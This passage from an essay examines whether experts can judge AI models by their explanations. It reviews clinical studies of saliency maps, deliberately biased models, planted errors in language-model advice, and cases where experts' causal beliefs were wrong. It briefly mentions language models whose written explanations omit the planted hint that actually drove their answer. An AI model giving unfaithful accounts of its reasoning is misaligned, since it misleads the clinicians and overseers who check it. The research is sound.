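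Another language model, GPT-5-mini, then splits an explanation into separate claims and compares them with the criteria. A claim gets 1 point if it fully matches a criterion, 0.5 if it partly matches and 0 if it doesn't match any. The score is the average:

T-FIX score = (1/n) Σ (points for claim i)

where n is the number of claims. Suppose an explanation of a high sepsis risk makes four claims: the patient is 72, she has a fever, her circulation looks poor and she seems anxious. If the first two fully match, the third is too vague for more than half a point and the last matches nothing, the score is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4, or about 0.63.

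With a simple prompt, six leading models from 2025 scored 0.83 to 0.89 on judging how polite a message was, but 0.36 to 0.56 on sepsis. Most of the correlations between these scores and the models' accuracy were weak or not statistically significant.

Havaldar and colleagues rightly present agreement with experts as separate from faithfulness. GPT-5-mini, which scores the explanations, is given the patient's data and the explanation but nothing about how the model reached its prediction. If a planted hint had decided the prediction and the model had then written about the patient's age and fever, the score would be just as high. Yet they also conclude that today's best models "do not appear to rely on expert reasoning", which doesn't follow from a score for what the models write, because a model could rely on the patient's age without mentioning it.

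They suggest training future models to give explanations that match the experts' criteria. This might make the explanations more useful to doctors, but the score would no longer be evidence of what a model relies on, because developers would have trained the model to produce matching explanations.

Other scoring schemes have the same limitation. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reviews the tools for grading models' clinical reasoning and finds faithfulness to be the weakest part. It identifies only one clinical study that tested faithfulness by removing evidence, and that study used multiple-choice questions. A real patient's record may run to hundreds of pages and repeat a finding in many places, so deleting one mention would reveal even less than it does in an exam question.

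Human graders can't see what produced an answer either. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten laypeople rate the three models' answers to 30 medical questions from an online forum. On a scale from 1 to 5, the physicians gave GPT-5 an average of 4.03 for medical accuracy, Claude 3.65 and Gemini 3.49. They also rated GPT-5's answers the most complete and the least likely to cause harm. The laypeople saw less difference between the models, and found Gemini's answers the easiest to understand. They tended to find GPT-5's answers harder to follow when physicians considered those answers more accurate and complete.

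The physicians also rated logical consistency, the measure closest to what an expert judges when reading a chain of thought. The three models scored almost the same on it, at 4.10, 4.06 and 4.02, although their accuracy scores were about half a point apart.

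## Whether experts notice faulty reasoning

The physicians who gave three language models almost equal marks for logical consistency weren't looking for any particular flaw. In other experiments, researchers have planted flaws in models or their explanations to see whether people would catch them. These experiments test the argument's third premise, that an expert will notice if a model's reasons don't match the causes she knows.

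### Doctors asked to judge a model

In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students to imagine that a company or regulator had hired them to recommend or reject image classifiers. One task was to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, and the other two involved butterflies.

For each image, participants first made their own classification and then saw an explanation of the model's. A saliency map highlighted either the relevant part of the picture or an irrelevant one. Next to it was an "F-score", which measured how faithful the explanation was. An explanation of this kind is a simple formula that imitates the model near one case, and its score is

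F = (altered copies of the case on which the formula matches the model) / (all altered copies)

The scores were always extreme, such as 0.95 or 0.05. A score of 0.05 means the map shows almost nothing about the model, so a careful reader should ignore what it highlights.

Participants rated each model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). When the explanation of an X-ray was faithful, the doctors rated the model 1.81 points higher if the map highlighted the right area, which is reasonable. But highlighting the right area still raised their rating by 1.11 points when the explanation was unfaithful. Faithfulness made less difference, adding 0.82 points if the map highlighted the right area and 0.11 if it didn't. Neither effect was statistically significant after Han and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran. One doctor reported checking "whether the model looked at the relevant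 anatomy".

The butterfly results suggest that neglecting faithfulness has little to do with medical training. Han and colleagues taught the students, but not the doctors, to tell male monarch butterflies from females. The students then rated a model with an unfaithful explanation 1.05 points higher if its map highlighted the right part of the butterfly. On the X-rays, which they couldn't read, the same students showed no clear preference for either kind of map. A short lesson was apparently enough to make computer scientists neglect faithfulness too. Han and colleagues also conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but only one of the four relevant comparisons was significant.

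The experiment was small, and the analysis of experts included only those who had classified all four images in a task correctly. The models were invented, and the researchers drew their maps in Adobe Illustrator, so the right and wrong areas were much easier to tell apart than they often are on real maps. The doctors had also only just learned what an F-score was, and some may have ignored it because they didn't understand it. Outside the experiment, doctors usually wouldn't have an F-score at all.

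These results partly support the third premise, because the doctors noticed when a map highlighted the wrong place. But they also approved of maps that revealed nothing about the model. A flawed model can come with such a map as easily as a sound one, so their approval of these maps was not evidence that the model was sound.

### Clinicians asked to diagnose a patient

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes a much larger experiment, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their X-rays and test results, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

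The clinicians diagnosed two patients without help. For six others they saw a model's predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. A random half of them also saw heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the model.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows that the heatmap for a patient without pneumonia highlighted the bones, whose density indicates a person's age, rather than the lungs. In an interview in The Hospitalist, Jabbour said the team had considered the flaws obvious and expected the clinicians to stop relying on the model when they saw them.

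Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points they gained or lost with a model.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased models by about 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The heatmaps could therefore have undone more than half of the harm, but they very probably did not undo all of it. Most of the harm came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that the patients didn't have.

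Saliency maps may add little even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and saliency maps. The gain from adding saliency maps was not significant.

Jabbour and colleagues ran their experiment as an online survey of fairly young clinicians (median age 34). The clinicians might have been more careful with a real patient, but they would also have had more interruptions in a hospital.

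### Shortcuts that nobody has mentioned

The heatmaps of the biased models at least showed the problem. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when people don't know which shortcut to look for. They planted three kinds of shortcut in training images: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. One network, which estimated bone age from X-rays of children's hands, had learned that a tag meant the child had not reached puberty.

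To confirm that a network relied on a shortcut, the researchers added the shortcut to images that the network had put in other categories. They counted the network as flawed if it then moved more than 85% of these images to the category linked with the shortcut.

In the part of the study with people, 200 participants rated whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. Some participants saw only the model's predictions, and others also saw one of three types of explanation:

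- saliency maps
- the training images that had most influenced a prediction
- concept scores, from a method called TCAV

To compute a concept score, someone first collects example images of a concept, such as stripes. The program finds the pattern of activity that stripes produce inside the network, then checks how often strengthening that pattern would raise the prediction for a given category. If it would raise the prediction for 90 of 100 images, the score is 0.9.

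These were the median ratings for the flawed model:

| What participants saw | No warning | Warning about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores tended to reject the flawed model. A warning alone did not help, since people who were warned but saw only predictions still gave the flawed model a 4. Even without a warning, people who saw saliency maps gave a sound model a median of 4 and the flawed one a 3, so the maps seem to have made them hesitate.

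Concept scores can only test for concepts that someone has already thought of. When Adebayo and colleagues looked only at scores for legitimate medical concepts, they couldn't distinguish the flawed networks from the sound one. Neither concept scores nor saliency maps reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it. If a network relied on blur, more of its most influential training images were blurred, but a person would have to know about the blur in advance to make use of this. Saliency maps also tended to highlight a hospital tag when the network didn't use it, so a watchful radiologist could reject a sound model.

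*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that some post hoc explanations may effectively reveal unknown shortcuts. But its method evaluates the explanations, and a radiologist could miss the necessary information even when a map contains it.

### Explanations that don't match the expert's own reasoning

Experts can also distrust a model that performs better than they do. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one junior obstetrician to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. Sonographers normally measure the head and look up the result on a growth chart, but in this study they had to judge by eye, which they had not been trained to do.

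Each participant assessed 65 images in three rounds, at least a day apart. They worked alone in the first round, saw the model's estimate in the second, and also saw its explanation in the third. The model was a network of the kind Rudin recommends for images. Its explanation showed the parts of training images that it had matched with the new one, so a clinician could see, for example, that the head looked like a 30-week fetus's.

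The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimates. Adding explanations reduced the error to 14.3 days, but this further improvement was not significant. The model alone was off by 9.4 days, so most of the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had used its estimates unchanged.

To measure how much the clinicians relied on the model, Nicolson and colleagues used

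weight of advice = (first estimate − later estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

If a sonographer first estimates 20 weeks, the model estimates 24 and she changes her estimate to 23, the weight is (20 − 23) / (20 − 24), or 0.75. The average was 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them, again not a significant difference. With explanations, the clinicians wrongly ignored the model about twice as often as they wrongly followed it.

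Individual results varied widely around the averages. Six of the ten clinicians became more accurate with explanations, two of them by 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. Nicolson's doctoral thesis, *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (2024), concludes that explanations can reduce trust and performance if they don't match how the user makes decisions. The published paper treats this only as a hypothesis. Agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1 on a five-point scale, but with ten people this could easily be chance.

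The clinicians' comments support the hypothesis only in part. One wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", and that clinician's error grew by 4.4 days. But the clinician whose error grew most found it interesting to see how the model reached its conclusion. Another couldn't understand why some explanations showed fetuses of completely different ages, yet that clinician's error fell by 2.8 days.

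### Wrong advice in fluent prose

A written explanation should be easier for a doctor to check than a heatmap, since it is in her own language, but it can also be more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

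Three reviewers, who didn't know which group a doctor was in, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the whole difference came from the three patients with flawed advice, scores for those patients were about 28 points lower.

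The doctors could choose whether to use ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of them consulted it.

The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how much of the gap came from harm. Doctors who noticed a planted error still had to work out the diagnosis alone, while the other group was given the right answer. Some of the 14-point gap may therefore come from the benefit of good advice. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) says the evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, which can't establish how large or lasting the effects are.

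Doctors can also underuse good advice. Sánchez cites a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from a medical journal's picture quiz. One group worked without a language model. The others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's own mistakes in the answers.

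Step-by-step reasoning helped most. Radiologists who saw it were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. The table, which shows how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, only partly supports this conclusion.

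| GPT-4's diagnosis | GPT-4's explanation | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning accepted a wrong diagnosis far less often than those who saw a list (the table counts only the first diagnosis in the list). But they accepted it as often as those who saw a single diagnosis with hardly any reasons, so the faulty steps didn't help them see that the answer was wrong. When the diagnosis was right, they accepted it at least as often with a wrong explanation as with a right one. Some had probably recognised the disease themselves and didn't need the explanation.

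These percentages are based on few cases, since GPT-4 got only four of the 20 wrong with step-by-step reasoning. A radiologist might have made the same mistake without GPT-4's help. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80% right, compared with 75% when it gave a single diagnosis), which accounts for part of the radiologists' advantage. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant effect.

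These trials tested doctors, so the results may not carry over to courts. If a judge relies on a language model's analysis and the parties can read it, the losing side has a strong motive to find the mistakes. But when a lawyer uses a model to draft a brief, the other side can't look for mistakes until she files it.

### Why experts miss the flaw

Experts may miss faulty reasoning because they don't have enough time. The FDA expects automation bias to get worse under time pressure. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found a few that linked over-reliance or confirmation bias to time pressure or very reassuring explanations. But the doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per patient, and the radiologists had no upper limit on their time.

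People don't always use the time they have. The clinicians in the ultrasound study spent an average of 17.2 seconds on an image when they saw only the model's estimate, and 19.6 seconds when they also saw an explanation. The difference could be due to chance, and 2.4 seconds is hardly enough to compare one fetal head with highlighted parts of several others. None of these experiments varied the time available, so they don't show how much it matters.

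Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, is another possible explanation. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians gave a model an average trust score of 7.55 when they agreed with its diagnosis and 4.8 when they disagreed. A dermatologist who is usually right should trust a model more when it agrees with her, so this difference isn't in itself a bias. Han's experiment is better evidence of confirmation bias, because the F-score gave the doctors a good reason to disregard maps they liked.

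Biased predictions about respiratory failure led clinicians away from correct diagnoses, which is an example of automation bias. If confirmation bias were the main problem, the clinicians should have kept their own diagnoses. When a doctor disagrees with the model, automation bias pushes her toward the model's answer, while confirmation bias pushes her toward her own. The two biases could also work together. A doctor who sees "pneumonia" before she has made up her mind may look for pneumonia on the X-ray, and find it. She could avoid this by writing down her own diagnosis first, though she might then be too reluctant to change it.

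A third possibility is that the explanation doesn't show the flaw. This is clearly true in some cases, such as the saliency maps for blurred backgrounds, or the explanations from language models that followed a hint without mentioning it. Medical knowledge wouldn't help a doctor spot those flaws. But this can't fully explain the results for the heatmaps of respiratory patients, which did show that the model was using the wrong part of the image.

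A doctor can see a bright patch over a collarbone on a heatmap without realising that the model has used the patient's age. None of the clinicians in the ultrasound study had used a heatmap to analyse an image before. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a model more as its output becomes harder to check.

The question researchers ask may matter just as much. Han and colleagues asked doctors whether they would recommend a model, and the doctors marked it down by more than a point if the map highlighted the wrong area. Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians what was wrong with a patient, and similar mistakes on the maps made little difference. The maps and participants also differed between the studies, so the comparison is only suggestive. But a doctor diagnosing a patient has many other things to look at, and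 she may give the model's reasons very little attention.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial of ways to draw doctors' attention to faulty AI advice. In the trial, 72 doctors with training in AI diagnosed six patients with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a rating and a coloured traffic light based on the average verdict of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest.

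So doctors do better when they are warned when to be suspicious. They may have read the recommendations with a red light more critically, or they may have just followed the light. If they just followed it, they would be no safer from a mistake that all the language models share.

### Inspecting the whole model before anyone uses it

Defenders of expert checks can reply that most of these experiments test them at the wrong stage. A busy doctor may overlook a strange heatmap, but a hospital could ask a few radiologists to examine the model before buying it. Judging the model would then be their only task, and they could look at hundreds of cases. If they found a serious flaw, the hospital could reject the model before it affected any patients.

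Looking at many cases should help. Suppose a radiologist has a 10% chance of noticing a shortcut from a single map. If each map gave her an independent chance, she would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of noticing it at least once in 30 maps. But the chances won't be independent if she misses the shortcut for the same reason each time, for instance because the maps can't show blur. And if one in ten maps from a sound model also looks odd, 30 maps will contain about three false alarms. She therefore has to look for a pattern, such as a highlighted corner on every X-ray from one hospital. A doctor who sees one patient at a time can't do this.

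The best evidence for this reply comes from the histories of specific models. The doctors in Pittsburgh questioned the asthma rule at a project meeting, with no patient waiting. DeGrave's team had time to swap the letters on X-rays after the saliency maps made them suspicious. The specialist who studied the European Court of Human Rights worked from a list of words drawn from thousands of cases. But people write about the inspections that found something, so nobody knows how many teams looked just as carefully at a flawed model and approved it.

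The experiments support the reply only modestly. Han's doctors acted as regulators and penalised irrelevant highlights, but they were judging invented models from one image each. Adebayo's participants also had to decide whether to recommend a model for use, and most groups didn't reject the flawed one. The group that did had concept scores, which summarise a model's behaviour over many images. That fits the idea that a flaw is easier to see in a summary of the whole model than in a single case. But the participants were not experts, the images were of dogs, and the group that rejected the model needed a warning as well as the scores.

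A direct test, which none of the experiments above ran, would give two groups of radiologists the same set of models, some flawed and some sound. One group would spend an afternoon inspecting each model, with maps for hundreds of patients and the ability to alter an image and rerun the model. The other would use the models to diagnose patients, with an explanation for each one. The researchers could then compare how many flaws each group caught and how many sound models it rejected.

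Inspecting a model in advance lets a hospital tell people where to look, which helped in two of the experiments. Before radiologists inspect a new model, the hospital could give them a list of shortcuts that earlier models have relied on, such as hospital tags, the letters that mark left and right, pacemaker wires and signs of the patient's age, along with a tool for testing how the model responds to each. Inspection in advance can't replace the doctor's judgement of each case, though, because some problems exist only for one patient, like the recent seizure that explains a fast heart rate.

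## When the model and the experts disagree about causes

When a model's reasons conflict with the causes an expert accepts, she will usually suspect the model. But the fourth premise of the argument for checking is that the expert is right about the causes, which is sometimes false.

Suppose an expert and a model each judge whether a factor raises or lowers a risk, and it must do one or the other. If the expert is right 90% of the time and the model 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated, then only the model is wrong in 18% of cases (0.9 × 0.2) and only the expert is wrong in 8% (0.1 × 0.8). The model is wrong in 69% of their disagreements. If the expert is right only 60% of the time, the same calculation gives 12% and 32%, and the model is wrong in only 27% of disagreements. These numbers are invented, but they show that a disagreement is strong evidence against the model only in fields where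 the causes are well understood.

### Heart drugs that did what doctors wanted and killed patients

In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that people who had survived a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often produced extra beats. They also had drugs that suppressed the extra beats. Many concluded that these drugs would save lives and prescribed them.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested this theory. *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* gives the entry conditions, which included a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and at least six extra beats an hour. The researchers first tried the drugs on each patient, and went on only with those whose extra beats became much rarer. They then randomly assigned 1,498 of these patients to one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide, or to a placebo. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991)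 reported the deaths over an average of ten months:

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients who took a drug. The researchers stopped giving both drugs in 1989. A second trial, of a related drug, also ended early because of extra deaths and cardiac arrests. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that the drugs had nonetheless suppressed the extra beats.

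Each fact behind the theory was correct. Extra beats did predict death, and the drugs did suppress them. But the extra beats may have been mostly a sign of a damaged heart, and the drugs could set off a more dangerous rhythm in a damaged heart.

Suppose someone had shown a cardiologist in 1985 a model that predicted a higher risk of death for patients on flecainide. She would probably have said that the pattern was due to confounding, since doctors give such drugs to their sickest patients. That explanation would have been reasonable, and refuting it took a trial that assigned the drugs at random, because nobody could have done so from hospital records.

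The trial changed what cardiologists believed, and they soon drew conclusions that the evidence didn't support. According to *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, guidelines extended the warning to related drugs and to other forms of heart disease without relevant data. Most of the trial's patients had recently had a heart attack, and few had undergone the operations that now commonly restore blood flow to the heart.

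*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* describes more reassuring results in children. In one study of 175 children who took flecainide, 20 of whom were born with heart defects, none had a cardiac arrest during follow-up. A larger analysis of children with heart defects or diseased heart muscle found no higher risk of cardiac arrest or death with flecainide than with other rhythm drugs. These weren't randomised trials, so doctors may have chosen flecainide for the healthier children. But a cardiologist who rejects a model for not treating flecainide as especially dangerous in such a child is relying on results from adults after heart attacks. Before she counts a mismatch against a model, she should check what evidence her field's view rests on and which patients it came from.

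Even knowledge that came from good trials can go out of date. Older trials found that beta-blockers, which slow the heart, save lives after a heart attack, but most of those trials took place before doctors routinely reopened blocked arteries with stents. In August 2025, two large trials reported results for patients whose hearts still pumped fairly well. REBOOT, with about 8,500 patients in Spain and Italy, found no benefit. BETAMI–DANBLOCK, with about 5,600 in Norway and Denmark, found that 14.2% of patients on beta-blockers died or had another serious cardiovascular event, compared with 16.3% of the others. A model that assigns beta-blockers no benefit for such patients would have looked wrong to nearly every cardiologist in 2000, but some would approve of it today.

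### Knee pain that the standard grade doesn't explain

Black Americans with knee arthritis report more pain than other patients whose X-rays look equally bad. Something outside the knee, such as stress, might make their pain worse, or the standard way of grading X-rays might miss some of the damage inside it. Radiologists grade the X-rays on a scale from 0 to 4 that researchers developed in the 1950s with white British patients.

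Most models that assess knee X-rays learn to copy the radiologists' grades, so they can't find anything that the grades miss. Emma Pierson and colleagues (2021) instead trained a neural network to predict how much pain patients themselves reported, on a scale from 0 (the worst) to 100. They had 36,369 observations of knees from 4,172 patients, and set aside 1,295 of the patients for testing. During training, the network received only the X-ray and adjusted its calculations to reduce

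(Y − Ŷ)² + λ Σⱼ (Cⱼ − Ĉⱼ)²

where Y is the reported pain and Ŷ the network's prediction of it. Each Cⱼ is one of 19 things that radiologists record about a knee, such as bony growths, and λ sets how much these count. The second part encourages the network to use medically meaningful features of the image.

The researchers then turned to the patients they had set aside and fitted the equation

pain score = a + b × (1 if the patient is Black) + c × severity

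Here b is the racial gap in pain between patients whose knees are equally bad. The gap was 10.6 points without any measure of severity. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced it to 9.7, so the grade accounted for only 9% of the original gap. Adjusting for the network's prediction instead reduced it to 6.1, so the prediction accounted for 43%.

Some of the 43% could have come from the network recognising Black patients and predicting more pain for them, since any prediction that is partly a guess at race will shrink the gap in this equation. But recognising race can't explain all the results, because the network also predicted pain better than the grade did within the group of Black patients.

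In another experiment, Pierson's team retrained the network without any Black patients, so it had almost no chance to learn a link between race and pain. Its predictions still accounted for roughly a fifth of the gap, 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grade did. Networks trained on equally large but mixed groups accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grade on average. The researchers attribute the difference to the value of diverse training data, which is plausible, but some of it could also come from recognition of race.

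The team also trained the network on four of the study's five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. On average, the network accounted for 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade, so it wasn't relying only on the marks of one clinic. It also wasn't just reweighting what radiologists already record, because its predictions were as strongly related to pain after the researchers allowed for all 19 features.

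The network had therefore probably detected real damage that the grade misses, but nobody knows what that damage is. The network also explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023) later trained networks to predict pain from more than 50,000 X-rays, but these came from the same long-running study of arthritis, so the finding still needs to be tested on patients recruited elsewhere.

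Pierson's team estimated that if doctors used the network's score instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement surgery would rise from 11% to 22%. They call this analysis speculative. Doctors would have to operate on some of these patients to find out whether surgery would help them.

### Putting a name to what a model has found

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, developed a way to identify such a pattern. They studied judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, who decide soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. The researchers trained models to predict what the judges would decide, rather than what the defendants would do.

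A network that received only the defendant's mug shot had an AUC of 0.625. Adding the charge, the criminal record and other information raised the AUC to 0.780. Since guessing gives 0.5, the photograph supplied

(0.625 − 0.5) / (0.780 − 0.5) ≈ 45%

of the predictive power, though on another measure it was about a quarter. Sex, age, race, skin tone and traits that psychologists had already studied, such as attractiveness, explained only 22% of the variation in the network's predictions.

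Saliency maps were no help with the rest. When the researchers tried one on a network that estimated age, it highlighted almost the whole face. They used this procedure instead:

1. They trained one network to produce fake mug shots and another to tell the fakes from real ones, until the fakes looked realistic.
2. They took a fake face and gradually changed it in whatever way most raised the predicted chance of jail, allowing only changes that left a realistic face. In one case, the prediction rose from 13% to 41%.
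3. They showed pairs of such faces to 54 people from outside the project, who guessed which face had the higher prediction and then learned the answer. At first these people did little better than chance, but after 30 pairs they were right 67% of the time.
4. They asked the participants to describe the difference. Nearly 40% mentioned how well-groomed the person was.
5. They had other people rate more than 32,000 real mug shots for grooming, and compared the ratings with the network's predictions and the judges' decisions.
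6. They trained a new network on pairs of jailed and released defendants who were equally well-groomed, and started again. This time about 22% of participants mentioned a heavier or fuller face.

The outside participants are important because, if the researchers had described the faces themselves, they might have read their own ideas into them, as people do with inkblots.

Judges jailed 23.3% of defendants overall. Defendants who were one standard deviation better groomed were 2.0 percentage points less likely to be jailed, and those whose faces were one standard deviation heavier were 2.8 points less likely. The researchers set aside 19,009 cases, which they did not analyze until a journal had accepted their paper, and the main results also held in those cases.

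Experts didn't seem to know about either feature. Ludwig and Mullainathan asked 15 people who worked for a public defender or a legal aid society how judges make these decisions, and nobody mentioned any aspect of the defendant's appearance except race. When these experts looked at pairs of mug shots, they guessed the judges' decisions about as well as the network did. Their guesses and the network's predictions each explained about 1.7% of the variation in the decisions, and together they explained 3.4%, so the experts and the network apparently used different information.

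Grooming could still stand in for something else, such as drug use, mental illness or poverty. The pattern remained when the researchers controlled for rough measures of these. They also ran an experiment in which people played the judge. The researchers altered the faces and assigned the criminal records at random, and participants were more likely to jail people who looked less groomed or had thinner faces. But the participants weren't judges, and Ludwig and Mullainathan say only an experiment in real courts could settle the question.

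A lawyer checking this model would object that a tidy beard is not a good reason to release a defendant. That objection would be enough to reject the model if a court wanted to use it to advise judges. But the model may still correctly describe how judges behave, in which case her objection applies to the judges. Appearance was somewhat related to rearrest, but the researchers estimated that the relationship was too weak to justify the effect of appearance on jailing.

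The two new features and all the known ones together explain only 27% of the variation in the network's predictions, so most of what the network uses in a face is still unidentified.

### Race in X-rays

Sometimes a pattern certainly exists but experts can't identify it. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to identify patients' self-reported race, which radiologists can't tell from an X-ray. On X-rays, the networks' AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, and they still did well on images from other hospitals.

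The team tested the obvious explanations one at a time. If the networks were detecting body weight, weight alone should predict race well, but body mass index had an AUC of only 0.55. Disease patterns and breast density on mammograms each reached 0.61. The researchers also cropped the images, blurred them and removed coarse or fine detail, but the networks could still recognise race, even in filtered images that looked blank to a person.

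Later work by Lotter (2024) suggests that the model relies partly on technical settings, such as how the equipment processes the image, rather than on the patient's body. The model would then be using a shortcut in part, but the settings don't seem to be the whole explanation.

The danger is that a network trained to diagnose disease from X-rays could use a patient's race in the same hidden way. No part of the image would show an expert what the network was using, so she couldn't check it against her knowledge of the disease. The knee researchers couldn't name their feature either, but they could show that it was related to something patients feel. Even without an explanation, a hospital can use test results to check whether a diagnostic network misses more disease in one racial group than in another.

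### When economists disagree about the minimum wage

So far the experts have mostly agreed with one another. When they don't, a model may pass or fail depending on who checks it.

Some disagreements arise because experts do different jobs, not because they dispute the facts. Mattioli and Pelillo point out that emergency doctors look for immediate causes they can change, while preventive medicine is more concerned with lifestyle and inherited risk. An emergency doctor might see little use in a model that relies heavily on family history, while a specialist in prevention might object if it were missing, and both could be right about what they need.

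Economists disagree about the facts too. In April 2024, California raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains from $16 an hour to $20. Michael Reich and Denis Sosinskiy, at the University of California, Berkeley, found that the increase did not reduce employment. Clemens, Edwards and Meer (2025) estimated that fast-food employment in California fell by 2.7%, or about 18,000 jobs, compared with the rest of the country.

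Theory allows for either result. If a restaurant can already hire everyone it wants at the going wage, a higher minimum only makes workers more expensive, so it has no reason to hire more. But suppose a restaurant in a small town has to raise wages to attract more workers, each of whom brings in $20 an hour. It pays everyone the same wage, and can get six workers at $14 an hour or seven at $15. Hiring the seventh would raise its hourly wage bill by $21, from $84 to $105, but add only $20 in revenue, so it stops at six.

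Now the government sets a minimum wage of $16, at which eight people want the job. The seventh and eighth workers each add only $16 to the wage bill, so the restaurant hires both. A minimum of $21 would put it out of business. Whether a minimum wage raises or lowers employment depends on how much power employers have over wages and on how high the minimum is, and economists disagree about both.

Suppose a bank uses a model to forecast employment at the restaurants it lends to, and the model predicts job losses whenever the minimum wage goes up. An economist who trusts the 2025 estimate would approve the model, and one who trusts the Berkeley study would object. If the field is evenly split and the bank picks its expert at random, the model has a 50% chance of passing whether or not it is sound, so passing is no evidence that it is sound. If the bank knows the expert's views in advance, it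 effectively decides the result when it picks the expert.

Before showing the model to economists from both sides, the bank could ask them to write down which results they would count as errors. They would probably agree that a higher minimum wage raises fast-food wages, and that a minimum wage of $50 an hour would destroy jobs. A model that contradicts either prediction should fail the check, whichever side runs it. On the disputed question, the bank should record the disagreement and compare the model's forecasts with what happens.

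### What to test first

An expert can investigate a mismatch in roughly this order:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| An error in the data | Compare a sample of entries with the original records, correct them and retrain the model | The pattern disappears |
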